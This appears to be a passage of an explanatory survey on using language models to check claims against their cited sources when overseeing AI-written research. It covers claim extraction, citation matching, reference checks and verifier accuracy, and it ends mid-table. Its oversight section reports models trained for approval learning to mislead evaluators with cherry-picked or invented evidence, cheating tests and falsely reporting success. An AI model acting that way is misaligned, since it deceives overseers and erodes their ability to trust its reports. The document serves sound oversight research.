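# Language models as checkers of claims against sources, and their use in overseeing AI-written research

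## What it means to check a claim against a source, and why overseers want models to do it

Checking a claim against a source means reading the document cited for the claim and deciding whether it supports the claim. Editors and referees do this by hand, and language models can do it too. AI systems now write research reports faster than anyone can read them, so the people who supervise those systems would like models to do much of the checking. A model in this role is a verifier (many papers call it a judge or a rater), and the model whose text it checks is the writer model.

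*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GopherCite, DeepMind's question-answering system. GopherCite wrote that "the ancestors of the domestic goat originated in western Asia" and quoted a web page on the history of goats. According to the quotation, the goat was one of the earliest animals people domesticated and was bred from a wild ibex in western Asia. Human raters marked the claim as supported. Most readers would accept it too, though a strict reader might object that the quotation places the domestication in western Asia and leaves open where the ibex originated.

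Small changes to the claim would produce the other verdicts. If GopherCite had said the goat's ancestors lived in South America, the same passage would contradict it. If it had added that herders first kept goats ten thousand years ago, the passage would neither support nor contradict that claim, because it contains no date. GopherCite did make an unsupported claim of this kind when asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3". It answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted verses about a rugby match that contain no date. The raters judged the answer plausible but unsupported.

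It can be hard to decide whether a source contradicts a claim or leaves it unsettled. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) discusses the claim "Shakira is Canadian" alongside a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. Its guidelines favoured the label "not enough information", since a person can hold two citizenships, though many people would call this a contradiction. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets with differing labels, including a plain yes or no, a scale with "partially support" in the middle, and a scheme that separates contradicted claims from claims that go beyond the evidence. It reduced them all to yes or no in order to compare models. With only those two labels, an overseer can't tell whether a rejected claim is contradicted and needs correcting, or is unsettled and may only need a better source.

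A verdict of "not settled" is an abstention and only weak evidence that a claim is false. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents with a strict program that tries to trace each reported number to the result it describes. Most of the claims the program could not certify were still traceable.

### The oversight problem

Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, but they use the term in two ways. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) used it for the problem of supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to ...". Google DeepMind prefers the term "amplified oversight" for this second problem, where humans lack ability rather than attention,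 because "scalable" can also suggest just a large number of inputs, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

AI-written research can also arrive in volumes that are hard for people to check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 preprints by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction on which two others depended. A referee who spent an hour on each manuscript, far too little for new mathematics, would need eighteen working weeks to review them all. *Comprehension Audits* found no literature on scaling human oversight to such volumes, and no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

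Weak supervision also changes what models write. Developers commonly collect human ratings of a writer model's outputs, fit a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the writer model to score well on it. When raters can't tell whether a text is correct, this training rewards the writer model for text that looks correct to them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects people's ability to spot a model's errors. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a two-choice question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training on a reward model specific to the question-answering task raised human approval by 6.0 percentage points but barely changed correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and their overall error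 rate reached 58.5%, worse than chance. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points, again with hardly any gain in correctness. The trained question-answering model had learned, among other things, to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. The models were small by present standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact figures will not carry over to today's systems, but this kind of training probably still pushes models to win approval without becoming more correct.

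Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that because developers train research agents for human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to look. They cite developers' own evaluations of current models on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They grant that many such failures are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry about harder tasks for which nobody has a test to run.

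### Why overseers reach for sources

Checking a claim against a source means judging whether the source supports the claim, which is easier than judging whether the claim is accurate. A rater may need expertise and days of research to judge the accuracy of a technical statement, but can judge whether a given passage supports it by reading the passage. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) add in *WebGPT* that it is easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support than for judging accuracy, so different raters agree more often. A second person can also repeat the check later with the same claim and passage to see whether the first verdict holds.

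Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts differ. Judging a whole research report is a fuzzy task, and checking one sentence against one paragraph is much crisper, though the goat and Shakira examples show that it still takes some judgement.

People could do all of this themselves, but they are slow. Li and colleagues cite a cost of about $15 an hour for human annotators, who finish about fifteen examples in that time. At that pace, checking a report with 300 claims takes twenty hours, so a verifier that works in seconds is attractive even if it makes some mistakes.

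The plan assumes that checking stays easier than writing. This is clearly true in the goats example, but less so when the source is long or technical. The question-answering evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues had the source text and were still fooled, because three minutes was not enough time to read it. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, concludes that AI systems produce research-like work more reliably than they verify it. That finding is about novelty, working code and scientific validity, which are all harder to judge than whether a passage supports a sentence, so it does not refute the assumption for source checks. It is, however, evidence against extending the assumption to research quality as a whole. Human approval at the end of the process can also be unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) treats human oversight as another stage of verification, whose reliability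 has to be measured like that of any other stage.

### Support and truth

A source supports a claim when someone who read only that source would accept the claim as stated. A claim can be supported without being true, and vice versa.

A source can support a claim that is false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited a page about the company's advertising slogan. Menick and colleagues list this answer as supported but false. A strict reader could object that the page supports only a claim about the slogan. More commonly, the source itself is mistaken. If an encyclopedia entry gives the wrong year for an event, it supports every sentence that repeats that year.

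Checking a claim against more sources does not always help. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn wrote false claims to get past increasingly strict checking procedures. The strictest required several reputable sources plus another that the evaluator had found independently. "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" still passed, supported by a Britannica entry, a CBC news article and two books by academics. Dunn both wrote and judged the claims, and counted any reasonable reading of a source as support, so the test shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

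True claims that lack support are just as easy to find. "No US President was ever an AI researcher" is true, but hardly any page would contain that sentence, and supporting it with quotations would require going through the occupations of every president. Similarly, few writers bother to deny that Red Bull makes wings grow. Menick and colleagues point out that a system required to quote a source therefore tends towards the false answer, because it can find a quotation for that one. When they tested one version of GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative.

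### Counting a verifier's errors

The usual measures are easiest to see in a small table with invented counts. In this example, a verifier has read 200 claims, and careful people have already determined which claims their sources support.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Verifier abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports the claim | 136 | 16 | 8 | 160 |
| Source does not support the claim | 6 | 30 | 4 | 40 |

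The verifier accepts 6 of the 40 unsupported claims, a false-pass rate of 15%. It rejects 16 of the 160 supported claims, a false-rejection rate of 10%. It abstains on 12 of the 200 claims, or 6%.

The other two measures need a two-way verdict, so abstentions and rejections both count as flags. The verifier flags 58 claims, of which 34 are actually unsupported. Its precision at finding unsupported claims is 34/58, or 59%, and its recall is 34/40, or 85%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which gives 0.69. The same formula gives 0.90 for supported claims. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.80.

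Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance. The verifier and the people agree on 170 of the 200 claims, or 85%. If both assigned verdicts at random, in the same proportions, they would agree on 62.6%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is (0.85 − 0.626)/(1 − 0.626), or about 0.60. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

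A verifier that accepts every claim would be right on 80% of these 200 claims. Its F1 on supported claims would be 0.89, almost the same as the working verifier's, but its kappa would be 0 and its false-pass rate would be 100%. An overseer who wants to keep unsupported claims out of a report should therefore ask for the false-pass rate first.

The denominator of an error rate also matters. Li and colleagues report false positives as a share of all claims. Half the claims in their test sets are unsupported, so the share of unsupported claims that a model wrongly accepts is twice the reported figure. They report 26.3% for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning on questions that domain experts wrote, which means it accepted about 53% of the unsupported claims.

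### From fact-checking datasets to models that cite

Large-scale work on the task began with FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification. Thorne and colleagues had annotators write 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, altering some by, for example, negating them or swapping one entity for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and for the first two labels they recorded the sentences that justified the label. Five people labelled a sample of 7,506 claims, and they did not fully agree: their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters. The best system of 2018 chose the right label 50.9% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, and only 31.9% of the time when it also had to find the right evidence.

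FEVER's claims were short sentences written by people. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) set a standard for text that models generate, called "attributable to identified sources". Its main test is whether an ordinary listener would agree with a sentence after "According to" and the source are put in front of it. In their example, a passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. A listener would agree that, according to the passage, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although the listener has to do the subtraction. The reply "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until someone specifies who "he" is and what time the reply refers to. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude factual truth from the standard and leave the quality of the source to a separate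 assessment. Menick and colleagues instead told raters to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false, so scores from the two schemes are not directly comparable.

WebGPT and GopherCite used this idea to train models. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with a command to save an extract from the current page as a reference. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, using the attached references so that they didn't have to research each question themselves. They preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators in 56% of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues also noted that this method encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly.

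GopherCite followed in March 2022. Software forced its quotations to match the source word for word, which guaranteed that they were real, and people judged whether they supported the answers. Raters found the answers plausible and supported for 80% of the factual questions in one test set and 67% of the requests for explanation in another. When the system declined to answer the roughly 30% of questions whose answers it scored lowest, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%. The scores came from a reward model trained on the raters' judgements, so GopherCite already contained a rudimentary verifier.

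Current verifiers take over the person's half of that division. The one that Jain and colleagues built at Google DeepMind splits a sentence into its factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotations, reasons about them, and then rates every claim and the sentence as a whole. For a long report that arrives with its own citations, the full job runs in this order:

1. Split the text into claims that a reader can understand on their own, and fetch the document cited for each.
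2. Judge each claim against its source.
3. Where no single passage is enough, combine passages from several sources and judge the claim against all of them.
4. Where the evidence is missing, abstain or search further.
5. Test whether the verifier shares the writer model's mistakes, and whether anything in the text or the sources is there to win a pass.
6. Choose which claims a person should look at, and what to put in front of that person.

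## Splitting a report into claims and fetching what it cites

A verifier needs a claim that makes sense by itself and the text of the document cited for it. A report rarely supplies either in that form, because its sentences depend on one another and its citations are only pointers. This invented paragraph contains most of the difficulties:

> Lake Orrin has made an inspiring recovery. After the county banned phosphate detergents in 2009, summer algae in the northern basin fell by 40% (source A). Ruth Hale credited the ban, while Anna Moss pointed to a new sewage works. She had measured phosphorus at the lake's outlet since 2003 (source B).

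The opening sentence is mostly opinion, so there is nothing definite to look up. A careful editor would split the rest roughly as follows, adding the names, places and dates that each claim needs.

| Claim | Source to check |
|---|---|
| The county around Lake Orrin banned phosphate detergents in 2009. | A |
| After the 2009 ban, summer algae in the northern basin of Lake Orrin fell by 40%. | A |
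| Ruth Hale attributed the fall in algae at Lake Orrin to the ban. | B, or none |
| Anna Moss attributed the fall in algae at Lake Orrin to a new sewage works. | B, or none |
| Anna Moss had measured phosphorus at the outlet of Lake Orrin since 2003. | B |

A language model can also do the splitting, but this model's mistakes (we call it the extractor) carry over into every later step. Suppose the extractor shortens the second claim to "Summer algae in Lake Orrin fell by 40%", while source A reports that fall for the northern basin and almost no change in the southern one. The verifier correctly rejects the shortened claim, and the overseer gets a warning about an accurate sentence. A dropped detail can also hide an error. If source A gives a fall of 14% and the extractor keeps only "Summer algae in the northern basin of Lake Orrin fell", the verifier accepts the claim and nobody notices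 the wrong number.

Pronouns cause similar trouble. "She" probably means Moss, but an extractor that picks Hale will produce "Ruth Hale had measured phosphorus at the outlet of Lake Orrin since 2003". Source B credits Moss with the measurements, so the verifier rejects a claim that isn't in the report. None of these mistakes would show up in the verifier's error rates, because it correctly judged every claim it received.

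### Choosing what to extract

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) scores the factual accuracy of long texts and leaves out statements that no source could settle. It defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details of time, place or relation needed to identify what it refers to in the real world. Its instructions exclude opinions, personal experiences, hypotheticals and advice. Earlier extractors kept every statement, including "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", from an answer about why beetroot is red. VeriScore processes one sentence at a time, but also reads up to three sentences before it and one after so that it can replace most pronouns with names. Three raters compared its claims with those of SAFE, an earlier system, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements.

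That comparison doesn't show how much VeriScore misses. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran it on 396 Microsoft Copilot answers in which people had labelled the sentences containing factual claims. It extracted nothing from about a third of those sentences. For an overseer, this is worse than occasionally extracting a claim it shouldn't, because no later step can catch an error in a claim that the extractor left out.

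Claimify extracts a claim only when it is confident of the reading. A model first removes the unverifiable parts of each sentence, or drops the sentence if nothing remains. It then looks for words or grammar with more than one meaning, and estimates whether a group of readers would agree on one meaning, given the question and the surrounding text. If they probably wouldn't, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside, even if parts of it are clear. Otherwise it rewrites the sentence and splits it into claims. It puts inferred words in square brackets, which lets a reviewer see what the model added, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

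Claimify might well set aside the sentence that begins with "She". That would avoid the mistake about Hale but leave the date 2003 unchecked. In the tests, Claimify set aside between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences, depending on the underlying model. An overseer should see a list of these sentences, since they have not been checked.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared the two systems with GPT-4o as the underlying model:

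| | Claimify | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted claims that follow from the text | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Factual sentences that yielded at least one claim | 93.9% | 67.8% |
| Checkable details that the claims covered | 87.6% | 56.1% |
| Non-factual sentences that yielded no claim | 88.3% | 97.9% |
| Claims with no harmful loss of context | 80.6% | 78.3% |

Claimify's developers tested it themselves on a single dataset, and a language model did much of the grading, though its grades mostly agreed with their manual spot checks. Even in these tests, Claimify missed about one checkable detail in eight.

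The last row counts a loss of context as harmful if restoring it would change the verdict or the evidence behind it. In one example, a podcast episode on electric vehicles contrasts John Smith's support for government regulations with the host's free-market views. "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear on its own, but a verifier that searches the web might find Smith opposing regulation in healthcare and reject the claim. A verifier that reads only the cited source should make this mistake less often, so the figure probably overstates the problem for citation checking.

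Claimify can also fail to flag missing information. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, but nobody can check it properly without knowing the period. The lake paragraph also omits the year by which the algae had fallen by 40%.

### How small a claim should be

Small claims are easier to judge, and when one is rejected, the overseer knows where the fault is. If a verifier rejects the whole sentence about the detergent ban, someone still has to find out whether the year, the basin or the percentage is wrong.

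But there is no natural point at which to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson show that the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags could be divided all the way down to "California exists". Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a description of a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Trivial claims like these nearly always pass, so including them raises a report's score without checking anything important.

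Splitting also loses the links between facts. The claims that the county banned detergents in 2009 and that algae fell by 40% may both pass, but the report is misleading if the algae fell before the ban. The table above therefore keeps the words "After the 2009 ban". Some sentences consist almost entirely of such a link and lose their point if split. Song and colleagues cite the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements.

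A reasonable compromise is to separate facts that could be wrong independently, and to add a claim for any order, cause or comparison that the report asserts between them. These added claims often need evidence from several passages, which makes them harder to judge. Metropolitansky and Larson cite earlier studies in which finer splitting did not consistently improve fact-checking, so there is little reason to split further.

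### Attaching the citations

Software can match citations to sentences by fixed rules, without a language model. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a parser for reports in Markdown, a plain-text format that chatbots commonly use. The parser tidies the spacing and removes blocks of computer code, which might contain text that looks like a citation. Then it builds a syntax tree, a nested map of the document's parts, and collects the citations from it, including numbers, ranges of numbers, footnotes and links. It merges repeated references to the same page and splits the text into sentences. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. The same report always produces the same result, which makes errors easier to trace.

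The backward rule fits how models often cite, but it is still a guess about what the writer meant. In the lake paragraph, the rule assigns source B to Hale's and Moss's opinions as well as to the phosphorus measurements. If source B is Moss's dataset, it won't mention Hale, and the verifier will report that the source fails to support the claim, when the actual fault is that the report gave no source for Hale's opinion.

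The rule also fails when a writer cites first and elaborates afterwards. If a report introduces Moss's measurements with a citation and describes the results in the next two sentences, the rule assigns those sentences either the next source cited or none. A checker could limit the damage by recording which citations it attached by the rule and reporting a failed check on any of those sentences as a possible missing citation.

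### Checks that need no judgement

Before a verifier reads anything for meaning, simpler software can test whether each link opens, each reference exists, and each quotation matches its source word for word.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and agents, all now superseded. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. The researchers looked up the dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed a link as invented if the archive had never saved a copy. They classed 3% to 13% of all links as invented, though the archive has missed some real pages. The rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents combined and 4.8% for models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounts for this gap, with a rate of 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's agent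 was only 3.5%, lower than for most of the models with ordinary search. When three newer models could use a small link-checking tool while writing, dead links fell below 1% of their citations.

A scholarly reference can be checked by searching bibliographic records. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts the title, authors, venue and other details from a reference and searches the web for them. If that search is inconclusive, it consults Google Scholar and publishers' records. It flags the reference if no record exists or if an important detail disagrees. On references from real manuscripts, the system missed 5% of 467 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 5% of 2,889 genuine ones. On the same references, GPT-5.2 missed 22% and wrongly flagged 48%, although it wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in a companion test. Shi and colleagues found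 that general-purpose models don't reliably run a search even when told to, which may explain why GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged so many more references in one test than in the other.

Invented references are rare, so a checker that wrongly flags 5% of genuine references would raise mostly false alarms. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Because ordinary mistakes had always left some titles unmatched, they counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. By August 2025 that increase had reached 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv, 0.27% in the journal papers of PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. At the arXiv rate, 10,000 references would include 39 invented ones. A checker as accurate as Shi and colleagues'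 system would catch 37 of these and wrongly flag about 514 genuine references, so a person would have to examine about fifteen flags to find each invented reference. This calculation somewhat understates the system's usefulness, because the system also looks for wrong authors and venues, while Zhao and colleagues counted only titles that don't exist.

A checker should search for a cited paper by title and then compare the authors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reviews research finding that, in AI-written references to real papers, the title is the most accurate detail and the DOI, a permanent identifier, is the least accurate. Searching by title therefore finds the most genuine papers. But matching by title alone would pass an entry that *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found in the computing education literature, which had a real title, the correct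 venue and entirely wrong authors.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Invented references have also become more common in published papers. Topaz and colleagues audited the biomedical literature and found one in 1 of every 2,828 papers from 2023 and 1 of every 277 from early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Most of the affected papers had only one or two, according to Fortune (2026), so an editor who checks a few references per paper will usually miss them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 85.3% of the invented references in a set of biology preprints were still in the journal versions after peer review.

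Gubailovsky (2026) reports in *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* that Stanford researchers tested twenty models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, on prompts from older papers about model failings. The latest models almost never made up a reference. This is consistent with the rising counts of invented references in journals, since papers appear months after they are written. However, the old prompts may be easier than writing a long report with a hundred links, and many people still use older or cheaper models. Checking that references exist is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort.

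Checking a quotation is simpler still. A program standardizes the spacing, line-end hyphens and quotation marks, then searches the source for the exact words. A match shows that the words are there, but the sentence before or after them may change their meaning. A working link shows even less. Onweller and colleagues found that most links led to relevant pages, but those pages often did not support the claims.

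### When the fetched text is incomplete or out of date

Many publishers block automated visitors with error code 403 (access denied). In one of Rao and colleagues' tests, 6.6% to 17.0% of each model's links returned this code, mostly from academic publishers. A check with a real browser found 99.7% of such pages live, so Rao and colleagues did not count them as dead. Onweller and colleagues' link check counts 403 responses as failures, which could penalise a report for citing journals.

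Paywalls are harder to notice when the page opens normally but shows only an abstract. If the figure for the northern basin is on page nine of source A, a verifier that receives only the abstract won't find it and may reject an accurate claim. Cutting off a long text has the same effect. Onweller and colleagues give the model that judges a page's relevance only the first 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. That is usually enough to identify the topic, but a model checking facts under the same limit would miss most of a research paper.

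Pages also change after the writer model has read them. A statistics page that is updated monthly may in May contradict a claim that was accurate in March. Missing text can even produce a false pass, for instance when the checker has only an abstract, which states a result without the limits given in the full paper. The best protection is for the writer's software to save a dated copy of every page it uses. When the checker has only part of a document, it should flag this to the verifier, which can then abstain.

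### Writing reports that are easy to check

Much of this work would be unnecessary if the writer model supplied its evidence in a form that was easy to check. *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that AI systems answer with exact quotations from primary sources, with the author's name and enough context to show what the words mean. A click would open the full document at the highlighted passage. A fast, simple model would check that the quotations match their sources, and the report would label the writer model's own inferences as inferences. When the stakes are high, a stronger model would also look for evidence for and against the claim, also quoted exactly.

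For the lake paragraph, this would put the sentences about the northern basin next to the 40% figure. The checker would no longer have to infer which citation belongs to which sentence, and the verifier would start from a short passage instead of a whole paper.

One commenter objected that the scheme works only when a source states the fact explicitly and at a suitable level, whereas people often want explanation or synthesis. The post's author agreed that most requests are for explanation or synthesis, and suggested that the model write its synthesis from the quoted sources and then check it against them. Checking the synthesis still requires a capable verifier.

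Copyright limits on quotation are a more practical obstacle. Another commenter reported that the instructions for Claude's consumer app limited it to one quotation of under fifteen words per source, which is too short for most passages that give a place, a period and a number together. The writer model may also pick a misleading quotation, a risk that Nakano and colleagues noted with WebGPT. The verifier therefore still needs access to the rest of the document.

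## Judging one claim against one source: how accurate models are, and which to use

Once a claim makes sense by itself and the text of its source is available, the verifier sends both to a language model in a single call, along with a rubric for deciding whether the source supports the claim. The model returns a verdict and usually a short reason for it.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from calculus. A report describes the Taylor series as "a finite sum of terms" that approximates a function near a point, and cites an online textbook. The textbook defines the series as an infinite sum. The correct output is a score of 0, for unsupported, with a note that the source defines the sum as infinite, not finite. A check of relevance alone would pass this citation, because the textbook covers the right topic.

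Their rubric is only a few lines long. Its criteria are whether the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim appear in the source, whether they match, and whether anything in the source contradicts them. A claim scores 0 if the source contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

### What the rubric has to settle

A rubric this short leaves many decisions to the model. If source A put the fall in Lake Orrin's algae at 39.6%, most people would accept a claim of 40%, but a literal reader might not. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer rubric that covers such cases. Under that rubric, rounding or a change of units doesn't count as a contradiction, and a figure for one year doesn't refute a claim about another. For a claim about what someone said, the model has to check the speaker, the words and the time separately.

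*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) includes a rubric for checking medical answers against quotations from clinical guidelines. The rubric forbids the model from using outside knowledge. The model may use the patient's question to work out whom the claim is about, but not as evidence. If the quotation contradicts one point in the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", even if it supports the rest. If it is unclear which of two verdicts applies, the model must choose the one that gives the claim less credit. That rule reduces false passes but increases false rejections, which is reasonable for medical advice but could give the editor of a long report too many warnings.

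Those warnings can be easier to handle if the checker gives more than two verdicts. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) grades citations in scientific papers as accurate, a minor error or a major error, and counts a claim that merely overreaches its source as a minor error. An editor can then read the major errors first.

Many rubrics ask for the reason before the verdict, in the hope that the model will think the case through, but the verdict doesn't always follow from the reason. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim and then judged it. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 27 claims whose evidence was mixed, and in 18 of these cases its own list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, this happened in 23 of 33 such cases. A written reason is still useful, since a person can read it and notice that the verdict doesn't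 match.

### Eight models on 624 citations

To test verifiers, Leung and colleagues generated overviews of 25 topics, such as Amtrak and Antarctic penguins, with a source for each claim, and combined the overviews into one long report. They then edited about 60% of the claims in 19 different ways. Some edits changed a date, a number or a name. Others swapped cause and effect, inflated a figure, turned a specific truth into an overly general claim, or replaced the link with one to a page on another topic. The report contained 624 claim-citation pairs.

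Six language models labelled every pair. A human reviewer checked all the labels and made the final decision wherever the models disagreed. They disagreed about factual support on 115 pairs. These were hard cases, and each model matched the reviewer on only 43% to 67% of them.

Leung and colleagues then tested eight models as verifiers, all released between August 2025 and the spring of 2026. F1 on supported claims ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidence intervals all overlap, so the test doesn't show that any of the eight is better than the others. Opus costs about 49 times as much per verdict as GPT-OSS.

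The verifiers caught most of the planted errors. On average, they rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest edits, such as crediting the wrong person, and nearly 100% of claims edited to mean the opposite. Their main fault was being too strict. Depending on the model, they rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the source supported.

The models at the two ends of that range have almost the same F1, so an overseer who compared only F1 scores would miss how much their errors differ. GPT-5.4-mini, with an F1 of 0.67, wrongly rejected 18% of supported claims, while GPT-OSS, with 0.65, wrongly rejected 47%. These figures imply false-pass rates of about 14% for GPT-5.4-mini and about 2% for GPT-OSS.

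The exact numbers are uncertain. All the claims come from a single report, and only about 115 were supported, so a false-rejection rate of 18% could easily be 12% or 26% on another sample. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were also among the six models that proposed the labels, which may have raised their scores. The labels are a little puzzling too. About 40% of the claims were never edited, yet only 18% of all claims count as supported, so at least half of the unedited claims weren't counted as supported. Either the original overviews cited many pages that didn't support them, or the labeling standard was very strict.

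Leung and colleagues also asked for a separate verdict on whether each source was relevant, and the models differed more on this, with F1 from 0.70 to 0.91. This was partly because the rubric asked whether the page provided "supporting information", which led some models to mark a page on the right topic as irrelevant because it contradicted the claim. It is better to ask a single clear question than to ask two that overlap like this.

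Planted errors may also be easier to catch than the overstatements that writers naturally produce. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) minimally edited scientific claims to go beyond their evidence, for instance by widening the population or deleting a hedge. The judges' verdicts changed less than they should have. This matters for research reports because changing one word can turn a result in mice into a result in mammals.

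Other tests have found closer agreement with people. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal research reports, a model and an expert agreed with a kappa of 0.82, compared with 0.58 to 0.70 for factual support in Leung and colleagues' test. Some of the legal labels concern whether the cited law or case exists, which is easier to judge than factual support. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared models with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The smaller, older Llama 3.1 8B disagreed on up to 29%.

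### The models of late 2026

Published results show only modest gains from newer models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports results on the same 495 claims for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a verdict with a probability and writes no text. The claims come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

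GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Astra accepted fewer unsupported claims than Jev (14% against 23%) but rejected more supported ones (about 27% against 18%, calculated from the counts that Do Rosario and Atef report).

They ran Astra as a cost-conscious company might, with a short prompt that told it not to write out its reasoning. In most calls it did no hidden reasoning either. A higher effort setting raised the score by only 0.3 points, but the prompt was the same and the model still reasoned very little. The result therefore reflects Astra's performance with little or no reasoning, and probably understates what it could do with more.

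Even Astra, the expensive option, costs far less than human labour. Checking a thousand claims cost $8.93 with Astra and about five cents with Jev. A report with 300 claims would cost under $3 to check with Astra, compared with $300 for the twenty hours that human annotators would need. The passages in this test were short, and checking claims against whole papers would cost considerably more.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best published average on the full LLM-AggreFact test set of 29,320 claims was about 79.5% in mid-November 2026. Decision models held the top five places. Hobbs and Hinson matched this score with their own company's system, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model.

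The newest general models seem to have gained most on evidence that isn't plain text. *SciTrue* (2026) tested models on scientific claims that rest on tables and figures. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.8 and 2.5 points lower on figures than on tables, while Qwen3-VL-30B, a smaller open model, scored 14.4 points lower. A verifier for research papers needs to read figures well, because many results appear only in a chart.

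### Differences in strictness

Much of the difference between verifiers comes from how much support they require. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on the same answers from AI research assistants. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. On 208 scientific claims with human labels, the five verifiers' false-pass and false-rejection rates also varied widely.

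| Verifier | Test | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small older classifier | 208 scientific claims | 3% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 208 scientific claims | 8% | 54% |
| AttrScore-3B, a small trained checker | 208 scientific claims | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 624 citations in one report | 2% | 47% |
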